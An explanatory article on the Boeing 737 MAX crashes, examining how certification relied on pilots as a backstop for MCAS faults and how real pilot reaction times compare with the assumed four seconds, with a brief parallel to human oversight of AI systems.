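# Pilots, drivers and AI overseers as the backstop for automation failures after the Boeing 737 MAX

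## What happened on the two 737 MAX flights, and what is an operator backstop?

The Boeing 737 MAX is a single-aisle passenger jet, the fourth generation of a family that dates from 1967. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified it on 8 March 2017, and airlines began flying it that May. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board, and a diver died while recovering bodies from the Java Sea, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). After the second crash, regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide for about 20 months.

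On both flights, a wrong reading from one sensor triggered flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise such a fault and stop it. This made the pilots operator backstops, people whom a design relies on to notice an automation fault and correct it before it causes harm.

For example, a car's cruise control might rely on a single speed sensor. If the sensor fails and reads too low, the car speeds up. The maker could fit a second sensor, or it could argue that the driver will feel the surge and press the brake, which switches the system off. If it relies on that argument, the driver's response becomes part of the safety case, which is the argument and evidence a maker offers to show that a system is safe enough to use. The argument may well be sound, since a surging car is hard to miss and drivers use the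 brake all the time. But the maker's claim about how drivers behave still needs evidence, just as a claim about the sensor's failure rate does.

### The stabilizer and MCAS

An airliner's tail carries a small horizontal wing, the stabilizer, with hinged panels called elevators along its rear edge. Pilots raise or lower the nose by pulling or pushing the control column, which moves the elevators. Holding a steady pull is tiring, so they also change the angle of the whole stabilizer until the aircraft keeps its attitude with no force on the column. This adjustment is called stabilizer trim. On the 737, pilots normally trim with switches on the control wheel, which run an electric motor. Automatic systems can run the same motor, and pilots can also turn a trim wheel in the cockpit by hand. The cockpit trim scale goes from 0 units, fully nose down, to about 17, with 4 as neutral.

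The MAX's engines had a larger fan than those of the previous 737, inside a redesigned housing. During preliminary design, Boeing found that they tended to pitch the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. (If that angle grows too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift.) Boeing responded with aerodynamic changes and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), according to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a September 2019 report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator. MCAS trimmed the stabilizer nose down when a pilot was flying by hand, the flaps (the wing panels that crews extend for take-off and landing) were fully retracted, and the angle of attack was above a threshold. Boeing originally intended MCAS for fairly high speeds and later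 extended it to low ones.

The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes on either side of the forward fuselage. MCAS originally acted on only one of them, so a single faulty vane could activate it. A pilot could stop or reverse the stabilizer's movement with the trim switches, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS trimmed the nose down again five seconds after the pilot released them. Each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its current position. In its review of the redesigned aircraft, the FAA (2020) concluded that several such commands could move the stabilizer so far that the elevators alone could not hold the nose up.

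Crews had a remedy in the runaway stabilizer procedure, a set of memorised steps for unwanted stabilizer movement. Pilots hold the column firmly, disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, move two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor, and trim by hand. In its hazard assessment, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise a continuous MCAS fault as a runaway and carry out these steps.

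### Denpasar to Jakarta, 28 October 2018

The Lion Air aircraft had flown for under 900 hours. The captain's speed and altitude displays had been dropping out since a flight from Tianjin to Manado on 26 October, and engineers had not fixed the fault. On 28 October an engineer in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left vane. Indonesia's transport safety committee, KNKT, found in its final *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) that the replacement had a bias of 21 degrees. The test fixture that the maintenance manual recommends was not available in Denpasar, so the engineer used the alternative test that the manual allows. The engineer did not record the readings and released the aircraft.

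It left for Jakarta that evening as flight 043. As the nose lifted, the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of an approaching stall, came on and stayed on for the whole flight. The captain's instruments showed a lower speed and altitude than the first officer's. Once the flaps were up, the stabilizer moved nose down for 10 seconds. The crew countered this with the trim switches several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself.

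The captain then used the cutout switches to cut out the motor. When he moved them back to normal, the trouble returned almost at once, and he cut the motor out again. The crew worked through three checklists, including the one for a runaway stabilizer, trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed in Jakarta at 22:56 local time.

So the backstop worked, though not at the first nose-down movement. The crew's report is more troubling. They wrote up the disagreeing speed and altitude displays and a warning light, but left out the stick shaker and their use of the cutout switches. The pilots had handled a dangerous fault so well that it looked like an instrument fault in the maintenance log. Engineers in Jakarta flushed part of the air-pressure system, cleaned an electrical connector, got satisfactory test results and released the aircraft at 02:30, with the vane that had the 21-degree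 error still in place.

### Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018

Flight 610 began its take-off run at 06:20 local time with 189 people on board. The voice recorder picked up no discussion of the previous day's trouble in the crew's briefing. The left vane read about 20 degrees higher than the right, and the stick shaker started as the nose came up. Within a minute the first officer had called out that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. He asked the air traffic controller what altitude the radar showed, and later what speed.

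At 06:22:33 the flaps were fully retracted, and a 10-second nose-down input moved the stabilizer from 6.1 units to 3.8. The captain trimmed back and called for flaps again. MCAS could not operate with the flaps extended, so for almost two minutes they kept it off, probably without the crew knowing. The flaps were then retracted again, and there is no conversation on the voice recorder about why.

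From 06:25:27, MCAS activated more than 20 times in about six minutes (26 by a count of KNKT's timeline). The captain countered nearly every activation by using the trim switches for three to nine seconds, which kept the stabilizer between roughly 4.5 and 6.3 units. He was containing the fault but had not diagnosed it. The first officer was meanwhile looking for the Airspeed Unreliable checklist. He told the captain he could not find it, then found it about 45 seconds later and read it out between radio calls and several heading changes from the controllers. The checklist matched the instrument readings reasonably well but did not help with the stabilizer.

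At 06:30:48 the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer also trimmed nose up, but in bursts of one to four seconds, against MCAS inputs that lasted up to eight seconds. In under a minute the stabilizer went from 5.4 units to 0.3, and the pull he had to hold on the column rose from 65 pounds to 93. The recording ended at 06:31:54, one minute after he said he had control.

KNKT concluded that the crew never identified a runaway stabilizer, and attributed part of their difficulty to the multiple alerts, repeated MCAS activations and radio traffic. Neither the flight manual nor their training had mentioned MCAS. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that KNKT listed nine contributing factors, with Boeing as the catalyst and other failures also necessary.

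### Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading. It instructed pilots to follow the runaway stabilizer procedure and leave the cutout switches in cutout for the rest of the flight. Regulators and airlines therefore knew what to look for when Flight 302 took off four months later.

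Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 left Addis Ababa at 05:38 UTC with 157 people on board. The timings come from EAIB's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), the final report of Ethiopia's accident investigators. Shortly after lift-off, the left angle-of-attack vane's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one showed about 15, and the stick shaker started. The NTSB attributes the failure to an object, most likely a bird, that knocked the vane off. The captain tried three times to engage the autopilot. The third time, it stayed on for 32 seconds before disconnecting.

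At 05:40:00, with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabilizer nose down for nine seconds, from 4.6 units to 2.1. The captain was pulling back with about 90 pounds of force, but he trimmed nose up for only two seconds, which recovered almost nothing. MCAS activated again at 05:40:22, and he held the trim switches for nine seconds, enough to cancel that input but not the earlier one. The first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, the captain agreed, and at about 05:40:38 they cut power to the stabilizer motor. When MCAS commanded nose down again five seconds later, the stabilizer did not move.

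The crew had used the right switches 38 seconds after the first activation. This also fixed the stabilizer at 2.3 units, much further nose down than before, while the aircraft was accelerating with its engines still near take-off power. An overspeed warning began at 05:41:21 and never stopped. The first officer tried to trim by hand and reported within seconds that it was not working. For two and a half minutes, the crew held an average of 94 pounds on the column. In certification tests, the airworthiness standards allow 75 pounds for a short two-handed pull and 10 pounds for a long one.

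Shortly after 05:43 the voice recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches being returned to normal. Two brief nose-up trim inputs followed, so the trim motor had power again and MCAS could use it. MCAS activated at 05:43:21 for about five seconds and moved the stabilizer to 1 unit. The aircraft was more than 40 degrees nose down and flying at 500 knots when the recorders stopped, 23 seconds after that activation began, and no one survived the crash.

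### The dispute

One crew out of three landed safely, but three flights are too few to say how often pilots in general would have done so. People who have studied the flights disagree about what they prove. One side holds that a competent crew should have stopped MCAS, because the cutout switches worked, pilots learned the procedure by heart, and a different crew had landed the same aircraft with the same bad vane the night before. The NTSB has not gone that far, but the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing its own comments on the Ethiopian investigation after EAIB left them out. According to AIN's *NTSB Cites Major Gaps in Ethiopian Final Report on Max Crash* (2022), the NTSB complained that the Ethiopians had not sufficiently considered the crew's performance. The other side holds that a design should not depend on pilots doing the right thing at once while the stick shaker is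 going and the instruments disagree. EAIB named the activation of MCAS as the sole probable cause, according to Flightradar24. Before the FAA let the MAX fly again, it required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how promptly the crew performs a procedure. Both positions can be right, because a crew may fly badly in an aircraft whose design relied on them too much. The NTSB seems to hold a similar view, since it found in 2019 that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from what Boeing had assumed.

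The same difficulty arises with AI systems. Many of the people who design them or write rules for them also rely on human oversight, in which a person monitors the system and can intervene, override it or stop it. Where that person is part of the safety case, what evidence is there that they will recognise a fault while other things may also be going wrong, and act in time to prevent harm?

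## How did the pilots' response become part of the safety case?

In late 2012, more than four years before the FAA certified the MAX, Boeing's engineers assessed how dangerous it would be if MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not. They concluded that pilots would cope, and that conclusion determined how rare the fault had to be and how much protection the system needed against it.

The American airworthiness standards for large passenger aircraft are in Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations (14 CFR), Part 25, where Section 25.1309 covers systems and equipment. Manufacturers mostly show that they meet this section through safety assessments, which the FAA reviews and accepts. An FAA advisory circular from 1988, AC 25.1309-1A, describes the usual method, but manufacturers may use another, such as ground or flight tests, if the FAA approves it.

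### How engineers rate a failure

The method begins with a functional hazard assessment. For each function of the aircraft, engineers ask what would happen if it stopped working or worked when it should not, and rate the severity of the result. According to KNKT, they do this early and without reference to a particular design, because the severity is supposed to shape the design. In the cruise control example, the car maker would ask how dangerous an unwanted surge is before deciding how many speed sensors to fit. Engineers then analyse the chosen design to check that it meets the requirements that follow from the severity.

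There are four severity classes:

| Class | Effect on the aircraft and crew | Permitted frequency per flight hour | Protection expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 | No numerical analysis |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margin, significantly more work | 1 in 100,000 | One sensor and one computer channel can be enough |
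| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, or a crew too overloaded or distressed to be relied on | 1 in 10 million | Formal failure analyses, and in practice two sensors and two hardware paths |
| Catastrophic | Continued safe flight and landing are impossible | 1 in a billion | Formal failure analyses, and no single failure may cause it |

The definitions come from an industry standard, ARP4761. KNKT gives the figure for catastrophic failures. The figures for minor and hazardous failures are in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), written by a panel of specialists from the FAA, NASA and foreign regulators. The figure for major failures is implicit in calculations on Satcom Guru, an engineer's blog that works through both official reports. The FAA's 1988 circular had only three classes, without a separate one for hazardous failures. A working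 group recommended an update in 2001, and the panel complained that the delay in updating it let manufacturers keep using "geriatric guidance".

For example, a fleet of 300 aircraft that each fly 10 hours a day logs 100,000 hours in about 33 days. A major failure may therefore occur somewhere in the fleet roughly once a month, and a hazardous failure about once in nine years.

Major and hazardous failures differ largely in how well the crew can still work. Pilots are busier and less efficient in a major failure but cope with it, whereas they can't be relied on to do their tasks accurately or completely in a hazardous one. The pilots' response therefore becomes part of the safety case, because an engineer who believes they will handle a fault can rate it major instead of hazardous, and the fault is then allowed to occur a hundred times as often.

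The engineer's belief that the crew will handle a fault implies a limit on how often crews can fail, although the engineer never has to write that number down. Suppose a fault would destroy the aircraft if the crew did nothing. The probability of losing the aircraft must then stay below 1 in a billion per flight hour. If the fault occurs once in 100,000 flight hours, crews may fail to deal with it no more than once in 10,000 times (1/100,000 × 1/10,000 = 1 in a billion).

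### The four assumptions

Boeing told the NTSB that it used four assumptions, among others, when it assessed MCAS hazards:

1. Pilots readily recognise a control input that they did not command. They can counteract it by moving the flight controls "in the normal sense", for example pulling back to raise the nose, and need no specific procedure.
2. Countering the failure takes no exceptional skill or strength.
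3. Pilots act immediately to reduce or eliminate the extra force on the controls, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight condition.
4. Crews follow the memorised procedures that they learned in training, and these eliminate or mitigate the failure.

These assumptions have a basis in the standards. Section 25.671 covers control systems in general, and 25.672 covers automatic ones. Under 25.672, pilots must be able to counter certain failures initially without exceptional skill or strength, by switching off the faulty system or overriding it with normal control movements. The first two assumptions nearly restate that rule. But the rule sets a condition that the design must meet, so engineers have to show that the design meets it rather than assume that it does.

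The third assumption comes almost word for word from AC 25-7C, the FAA's guide to certification flight tests. The guide defines short-term control forces as those a pilot holds briefly before trimming them away. It says testers should assume that pilots re-trim immediately, even after a failure, and so treat these forces as brief. This matters because the standards allow a far heavier pull in the short term than in the long term, and the Ethiopian crew had to keep pulling for minutes.

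For the fourth assumption, Boeing could point to the guidance on 25.1309, which lets manufacturers assume that pilots respond to failures appropriately. That permission depends partly on the manufacturer showing that the controls, monitoring and warnings are designed to minimise crew errors. Section 25.1309 also requires the manufacturer's analysis to consider the warning cues the crew gets and the action it has to take.

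In a 2019 presentation, Boeing told investigators why it had rated unintended MCAS operation as major in the normal flight envelope, the range of speeds and manoeuvres in which an aircraft spends nearly all its time. Boeing said pilots would readily notice the stabilizer moving, because the trim wheel turns, the flight path changes or the column gets heavier. It said they could return to level flight with the column alone or with trim, and would treat continuous nose-down inputs as a runaway stabilizer.

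### Why one sensor was enough

Satcom Guru gives the declared failure rate of an angle-of-attack vane as 1 in 100,000 flight hours. That is the limit for a major hazard, so a system that depended on one vane could meet the requirement. The limit for a hazardous rating is a hundred times stricter, and one vane with that failure rate would not have met it. Two independent vanes with the same failure rate would both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Most of the hardware for a redundant system was already on the aircraft, which had a second vane and, according to Satcom Guru, two processors in each flight control computer that could check each other.

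The major rating also meant that Boeing did not have to carry out two of the more rigorous studies, according to a KNKT finding reproduced by the aviation news site AirInsight. One is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers trace the effects of each component's failure. The other is fault tree analysis, in which they start from a bad outcome and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

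Boeing did rate a false MCAS activation hazardous if it happened outside the normal envelope, for example during a steep, tightening turn. The limit for this fault was 1 in 10 million per flight hour. A design that relied on a single vane still met it, because Boeing multiplied the chance of a malfunction by the chance that the aircraft was in this outer region, which the flight test guide puts at 1 in 1,000. A malfunction could therefore occur once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit (1/10,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10 million). As Satcom Guru points out, this allowed a malfunction rate ten times higher for the worse version of the fault than for the milder one.

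The Joint Authorities Technical Review panel objected that this was not standard industry practice. In its view, the 1-in-1,000 figure was meant to help testers choose which handling tests to fly and should not be used to calculate failure rates. The multiplication is also valid only if the two events are independent, and a malfunction that pitches the aircraft down could itself take it out of its normal envelope.

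### What the simulator tests covered

Boeing checked its ratings with pilots in a full-motion engineering simulator. In the first tests, in late 2012, MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. The pilots faced an unwanted nose-down movement in a steadily tightening turn and in level flight. Boeing assessed a movement up to the MCAS limit and one equivalent to three seconds of runaway trim, and rated both major.

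Boeing created the fault by moving the simulated stabilizer directly, at the speed and for the duration that MCAS would have moved it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and saw the nose drop. They let the movement run to the MCAS limit and beyond, then recovered with the elevators alone, without needing the cutout switches. The tests were decent evidence that a pilot who knew about one such movement could overcome it.

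The wrong angle-of-attack reading that activated MCAS on all three flights also set off the stick shaker and made the instrument displays conflict. Neither appeared in Boeing's simulator tests, because Boeing moved the stabilizer directly. Boeing told the NTSB it was evaluating the pilots' response regardless of the underlying cause. That is a reasonable way to find out whether pilots can counter the movement but a poor way to find out whether they will recognise it, because recognition depends on what else is happening in the cockpit. A pilot who sees the trim wheel turning while everything else is normal has little reason to suspect another problem. The crew of Lion Air 610 had other warnings to explain, and went looking for a different checklist.

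The stabilizer safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed did not include the other alerts either. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had designed human factors tests, which check how well a design suits its operators, for MCAS. Boeing had not identified MCAS as subject to 25.1302, the rule on equipment that flight crews use. Satcom Guru describes how a test can become circular when engineers specify the steps that pilots will take, the pilots take them, and the result then serves as evidence for the assumption that pilots take those steps.

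### The 2016 change

In March 2016, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the stabilizer at low speed from 0.6 degrees to 2.5, to improve how the aircraft behaved near a stall. The high-speed limit stayed at about 0.65 degrees. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full low-speed command took a little over nine seconds, about as long as the first nose-down inputs on the accident flights.

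Boeing reassessed the hazards and kept the rating at major. According to KNKT, Boeing considered the high-speed case the critical one. Air flowing faster over the tail produces more force for the same angle, so a small movement at high speed can do more than a larger one at low speed. Boeing's pilots had given the high-speed case the more severe rating, and neither the aerodynamics nor the high-speed limit had changed much since. The worst case sets the overall rating, so the low-speed case, rated only minor, did not change it. Boeing's engineers decided they did not need a new piloted simulation of the three-second runaway at low speed, because three seconds was too short for MCAS to reach its new limit.

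It is unclear whether any pilot tried the full 2.5 degrees. In the factual part of its report, KNKT writes that Boeing evaluated the low-speed maximum in the simulator and rated it minor. In the analysis part, which Satcom Guru quotes, KNKT writes that Boeing simulated the high-speed limit of 0.6 degrees but never the low-speed one. AirlineRatings, an aviation website, also reported that Boeing did not test the full movement. The NTSB mentions that pilots did a re-evaluation in the motion simulator but does not give the size of the movement. If KNKT's analysis is right, Boeing relied on engineering judgement alone when it rated the condition that arose on the accident flights as minor.

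There is less doubt about repeated activations. According to the KNKT analysis, Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed them and judged them no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that pilots would trim out each input before the next arrived. If pilots do that, the stabilizer is never more than 2.5 degrees out of place, however many times MCAS activates. If they don't trim at all, two activations put it 5 degrees out, and partial trimming leaves an error that grows with each activation. The third assumption began as a way of deciding how long a test pilot holds a heavy column, but it was now also the justification for not testing the most dangerous behaviour of MCAS. KNKT later arranged simulator sessions in which MCAS activated fully twice with no trimming in between, and one participant described the column as "too heavy".

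Boeing also failed to update some of the safety paperwork. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that neither the certification plans nor the preliminary safety assessment described the extension to low speeds. The Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019) quotes KNKT's conclusion that the new limit allowed much more movement than the original safety assessment specified.

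The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, while important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal documents. The summary also arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design. The FAA at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review, then delegated them to the Boeing unit that it authorises to certify on its behalf. That unit had about 1,500 people, and the FAA office overseeing it had 45. The panel believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

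### Was it Boeing's error or the FAA's?

Boeing says it followed the rules. It told the NTSB that it uses the same assumptions to assess flight control systems on all its models, and that these assumptions are consistent with 25.671, 25.672 and AC 25-7C. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, both Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. The record of earlier aircraft also supports Boeing's defence. Satcom Guru counts about 30 false high readings from angle-of-attack sensors on Boeing aircraft over 18 years, none of which led to a significant incident until MCAS.

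However, the earlier aircraft gave pilots more help. From the 707 onwards, Satcom Guru explains, Boeing fitted switches that stopped the stabilizer motor when a pilot pulled the column back against a nose-down movement. Almost any pilot pulls back when the nose drops, so pilots could stop a runaway without diagnosing it. MCAS had to override those switches because it was designed to push the nose down while the pilot was pulling back. On the MAX, a pilot also had to use the trim switches or the cutout switches. Decades of safe flying with the old arrangement were therefore weak evidence that the new one was safe.

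Boeing also did not always follow its own process instructions for safe design, which required it to consider removing a hazard or designing protections against it before relying on pilot action. In a passage that Satcom Guru quotes, the Joint Authorities Technical Review panel found that Boeing had used pilot action as the primary protection against MCAS hazards before considering either option.

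The NTSB accepted that the FAA's guidance permitted Boeing's assumptions, but criticised both the company and the guidance. Boeing had not examined how several simultaneous alerts might affect the pilots' choice of procedure, so its hazard assessment did not adequately account for what crews would face. The FAA let manufacturers assume a correct response without clearly directing them on how to take multiple alerts into account. Because the same guidance applied to everyone, the NTSB worried that other manufacturers had made similar assumptions about their aircraft. It also pointed to Air France flight 447, an Airbus that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. French investigators found that a succession of failure messages had not helped that crew to diagnose the problem. The House committee's majority staff argued that the rules needed repair because they had allowed a compliant aircraft type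 to have two crashes in five months.

The NTSB issued its report on 26 September 2019, with seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing redo the MAX assessments with all the alerts included, and change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. It also asked the FAA to have other manufacturers of American-certified airliners do the same, and to tell foreign regulators about the problem. Two recommendations concerned cockpit tools that would help crews see which action to take first when several alerts occur at once.

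In the remaining two recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop methods for validating manufacturers' assumptions about how pilots recognize and respond to failures, and then to write those methods into its regulations and guidance. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already found in 2002 that no method existed for evaluating the probability of human error in operating a particular design. Without one, nobody could have shown that crews would miss a fault like this one no more than once in 10,000 times.

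## How fast were pilots assumed to react, and how fast do they react?

MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second. A pilot who stopped it after four seconds had about 1.1 degrees to undo, and one who let the command finish had 2.5. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, the certification of the MAX assumed that the pilot would stop it after four seconds, when the movement should not have caused much trouble.

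The four seconds consist of recognition time, which is how long a person takes to notice that something is wrong, and reaction time, which is the further delay before they start to correct it. FAA guidance commonly allows one second for recognition and three for reaction. A driver whose cruise control surges, for example, may feel the car speeding up within a second, then spend several more wondering whether the road has begun to slope downhill.

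### Where the four seconds came from

The figures began as instructions to test pilots. When a manufacturer tests an autopilot failure in flight, the test pilot knows which failure is coming and could correct it at once, which would make it look milder than it would be on an airline flight. The FAA's circular on autopilots and related systems, AC 25.1329-1C, therefore recommends that test pilots allow at least one second for recognition and then wait one to three seconds before starting recovery, depending on the phase of flight. *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) quotes a similar rule from the 2018 edition of the flight test guide. That rule accepts a delay of three seconds in climb, cruise and descent, and one second when the crew should be watching the system closely, as on approach or between lift-off and flap retraction.

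The Joint Authorities Technical Review panel traced the three-second figure to guidance from 1968, when crews monitored the autopilot constantly. Autopilots have become more reliable since then, and the panel doubted that pilots still watch them as closely. It found no studies supporting either the recognition time or the reaction time, and said it was not clear what the FAA had based them on.

Section 25.255 of 14 CFR contains a separate three-second figure. It requires an aircraft to remain controllable when the stabilizer is out of position by the amount it would move in three seconds. The panel said this rule was for jet upsets, in which an airliner suddenly departs from normal flight. The MAX calculation used the ordinary electric trim speed with the flaps up, 0.2 degrees per second, which gives 0.6 degrees. At the MCAS speed, three seconds would have given about 0.8 degrees. The choice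 of three seconds made a much larger difference than the choice of speed, because an MCAS command could run for nine seconds.

Manufacturers appear to have used the test pilots' delay to predict how quickly airline crews would react. But the delay was the minimum time that a pilot who knew about the failure had to wait before acting, so it gave no reason to assume that a pilot who didn't know about the failure would act within that time. The guidance also required manufacturers to justify a recognition time only if it was shorter than one second, so they could use the standard figure without any evidence for it.

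In a covering letter, the panel's chair, Christopher Hart, accepted that the standards had served the industry well for decades. That is reasonable, since a rough figure does little harm if the fault is obvious and the aircraft stays controllable for a long time. The original version of MCAS was also less sensitive to delay. It had a limit of 0.6 degrees and stopped after about two seconds, so a slow pilot had no more stabilizer movement to undo than a quick one, although the nose would have been dropping for longer. After Boeing raised the low-speed limit to 2.5 degrees, a slow pilot also had more stabilizer movement to undo.

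### The ten-second run

Boeing had some evidence that a slow response could be disastrous. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that a Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator, and the result was judged catastrophic. Boeing rated the same fault "major" in the normal flight envelope, which is two classes less severe.

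The run shows that rating the failure as major depended on crews responding faster than this pilot did, though one run by one pilot cannot show how often airline crews would be that slow. If a ten-second response loses the aircraft, a failure that happens as often as the major limit allows would meet the catastrophic limit only if no more than about one crew in 10,000 took that long.

Beringer and Harris (1997), as summarised by Chandra and colleagues, tested how pilots respond to a fault that resembles an MCAS failure. Private and other general aviation pilots with at least 300 flight hours flew a fixed simulator of the Piper Malibu, a light aircraft. In one of the four autopilot failures, the trim ran away and pitched the nose up. Holding down a switch interrupted the movement, but only pulling a circuit breaker stopped it permanently. The 25 pilots took an average of 10.46 seconds to respond,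 and all but one took more than three. They then took another 35.4 seconds on average to pull the breaker, ranging from about 5 seconds to 110. Only three gave the best response, which was to hold the switch and then pull the breaker.

Airline pilots would probably do better, since they train more and fly in pairs. But other experiments with faults that call for immediate action have also produced times well above four seconds. Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, describe flight simulations from the early 1980s, all on one aircraft, in which pilots received an alert that required immediate action. They took two to three seconds to detect the message, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to begin doing it. The researchers concluded that a design should allow eight to eleven seconds. The decision took more than half of that time, whereas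 the FAA's figures include it in three seconds of reaction time.

### Test pilots and airline pilots

Test pilots supplied much of the evidence in certification, so it matters whether other pilots respond as they do. Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Test Pilot and Airline Pilot Differences in Facing Unexpected Events*, put eight test pilots and eight airline pilots through three emergencies in an Airbus A320 simulator in Shanghai. All 16 had been A320 captains.

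| Emergency | Warning? | What the researchers timed | Test pilots (average) | Airline pilots (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind shear after take-off | Yes | Warning to full throttle | 3.96 seconds | 4.05 seconds |
| Jammed stabilizer on approach | Yes | Warning to pressing the trim control | 5.54 seconds | 4.86 seconds |
| Blocked airspeed tubes in the climb | No | Blockage to levelling the aircraft | 23.38 seconds | 42.63 seconds |

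The two groups were about equally fast when they had a warning, with no statistically significant differences, but the airline pilots took nearly twice as long without one. The third emergency is also the closest to what the Lion Air 610 crew thought was happening, since they were looking for the Airspeed Unreliable checklist.

The study is small, and the 42.63 seconds is not directly comparable with the four-second assumption, because the clock ran until the aircraft was level and so included flying the manoeuvre as well as noticing and deciding. The test pilots also had more experience, with about 10,700 flight hours on average against 7,250, which may explain part of the gap. But conditions were favourable for all the pilots, because the researchers had instructed them to deal with unexpected events and an experienced instructor sat in the other seat. The average time in both emergencies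 with a warning was still about four seconds or more, so a substantial share of these pilots must have taken longer than the four seconds assumed.

### Familiar and unfamiliar faults

Airline pilots respond well to emergencies that occur the way they practised them. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013) gave 18 working Boeing 747 pilots a set of emergencies in a high-fidelity simulator. When the emergencies matched the training versions, all 18 pilots responded correctly and with little variation. When the same emergencies occurred in circumstances that differed from training, performance could fall below the minimum standard. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that the pilots' recognition and reaction times were substantially longer than the FAA's figures, even when the pilots expected the event.

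This result supports both sides of the dispute about the crashes. It supports the view that pilots can carry out memorised procedures, including the one for a runaway stabilizer, but it also suggests that a good simulator score is weak evidence that a pilot will recognise the same fault in another form. MCAS stopped and started again, unlike a conventional runaway, which is continuous, and it did so amid other alerts that compete for attention and may startle the crew.

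Clewley and Nixon (2023) tried to measure the effect of unfamiliarity separately. They randomly divided 56 pilots, who all flew the same type of aircraft for one European short-haul airline, into two equal groups. Each pilot saw a list of eight events and had 60 seconds to drag each one into a box for the most appropriate of three responses. Four events were the same for everyone and did not count towards accuracy. For one group, the researchers drew the other four at random from all 169 events in the aircraft's emergency checklist. For the other group, they drew them from the sections on flight controls and on instruments and automatic flight, where they expected the events to be unusual. The pilots' ratings later confirmed that these events were unusual.

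The first group chose the right response 96.4% of the time (4 wrong answers out of 112) and the second 76.8% (26 wrong out of 112). The first group finished the list in 35.2 seconds on average and the second in 45.3. If the whole difference came from the four unusual events, each added about 2.5 seconds.

The pilots did this experiment online and did not fly, although Cardosi and colleagues describe it as simulated flight. The times measure how long the pilots took to sort a list and do not indicate how long a crew would take in the air. The accuracy result may be more worrying. The pilots chose the wrong response to nearly a quarter of the unusual events, even though the list named each fault and they did not have to work it out from a shaking column and a turning trim wheel.

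An experiment by Au (2005) did test whether pilots could recognize a failure without the usual advance notice. According to Chandra and colleagues, airline pilots sat in front of a poster of a cockpit while the experimenter described a normal flight and then introduced the signs of a failure. One of the five failures was a runaway stabilizer, and none had its own warning light. The pilots had difficulty identifying the cause and choosing the procedure. Common errors included leaving out steps, doing them in the wrong order and using the wrong checklist. A poster gives far fewer cues than an aircraft, so the experiment probably overstates how often pilots would misidentify a fault in flight.

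Timing only the first action can also overstate how quickly pilots correct a problem. A 1986 Flight Safety Foundation study found that pilots responded to a ground proximity warning within about five seconds, but in many encounters they raised the nose too slowly and too little to clear the terrain. Similarly, on Ethiopian 302, the captain responded to the first MCAS command with two seconds of nose-up trim, but undoing the whole command at the ordinary trim speed would have taken more than 12 seconds.

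### Why no single figure will do

Cardosi and colleagues at the Volpe Center, a US government transport research centre, advise against expecting much from replacing the four-second assumption with a better number, perhaps ten seconds. They found that the more specific a result is, such as a response time in seconds to a given situation, the less it applies elsewhere. Performance depends on the task, the circumstances, the pilots, training, workload, fatigue and company culture. They regard performance in a simulator as a best case.

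The reaction times in their review vary widely. In early tests of a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision, pilots took between one and seven seconds to move the controls. With a later prototype, which alerted them to the other aircraft 40 seconds beforehand, they averaged under two seconds. The NTSB allowed 35 seconds for the crew of the Airbus that ditched in the Hudson River in 2009 to recognise the bird strike, understand how much thrust they had lost and choose a course of action. The NTSB did not base this figure on referenced data, but few people would call such a response slow.

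The Joint Authorities Technical Review therefore recommended that manufacturers provide a validated response time for each failure, accounting for everything else the crew would see and hear, and that test pilots wait that long before starting to recover. Manufacturers broadly agreed. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), written by human factors specialists for the General Aviation Manufacturers Association, would let companies keep using standard times if they validate them with representative pilots in a representative setting. American law now also requires realistic assumptions about response times.

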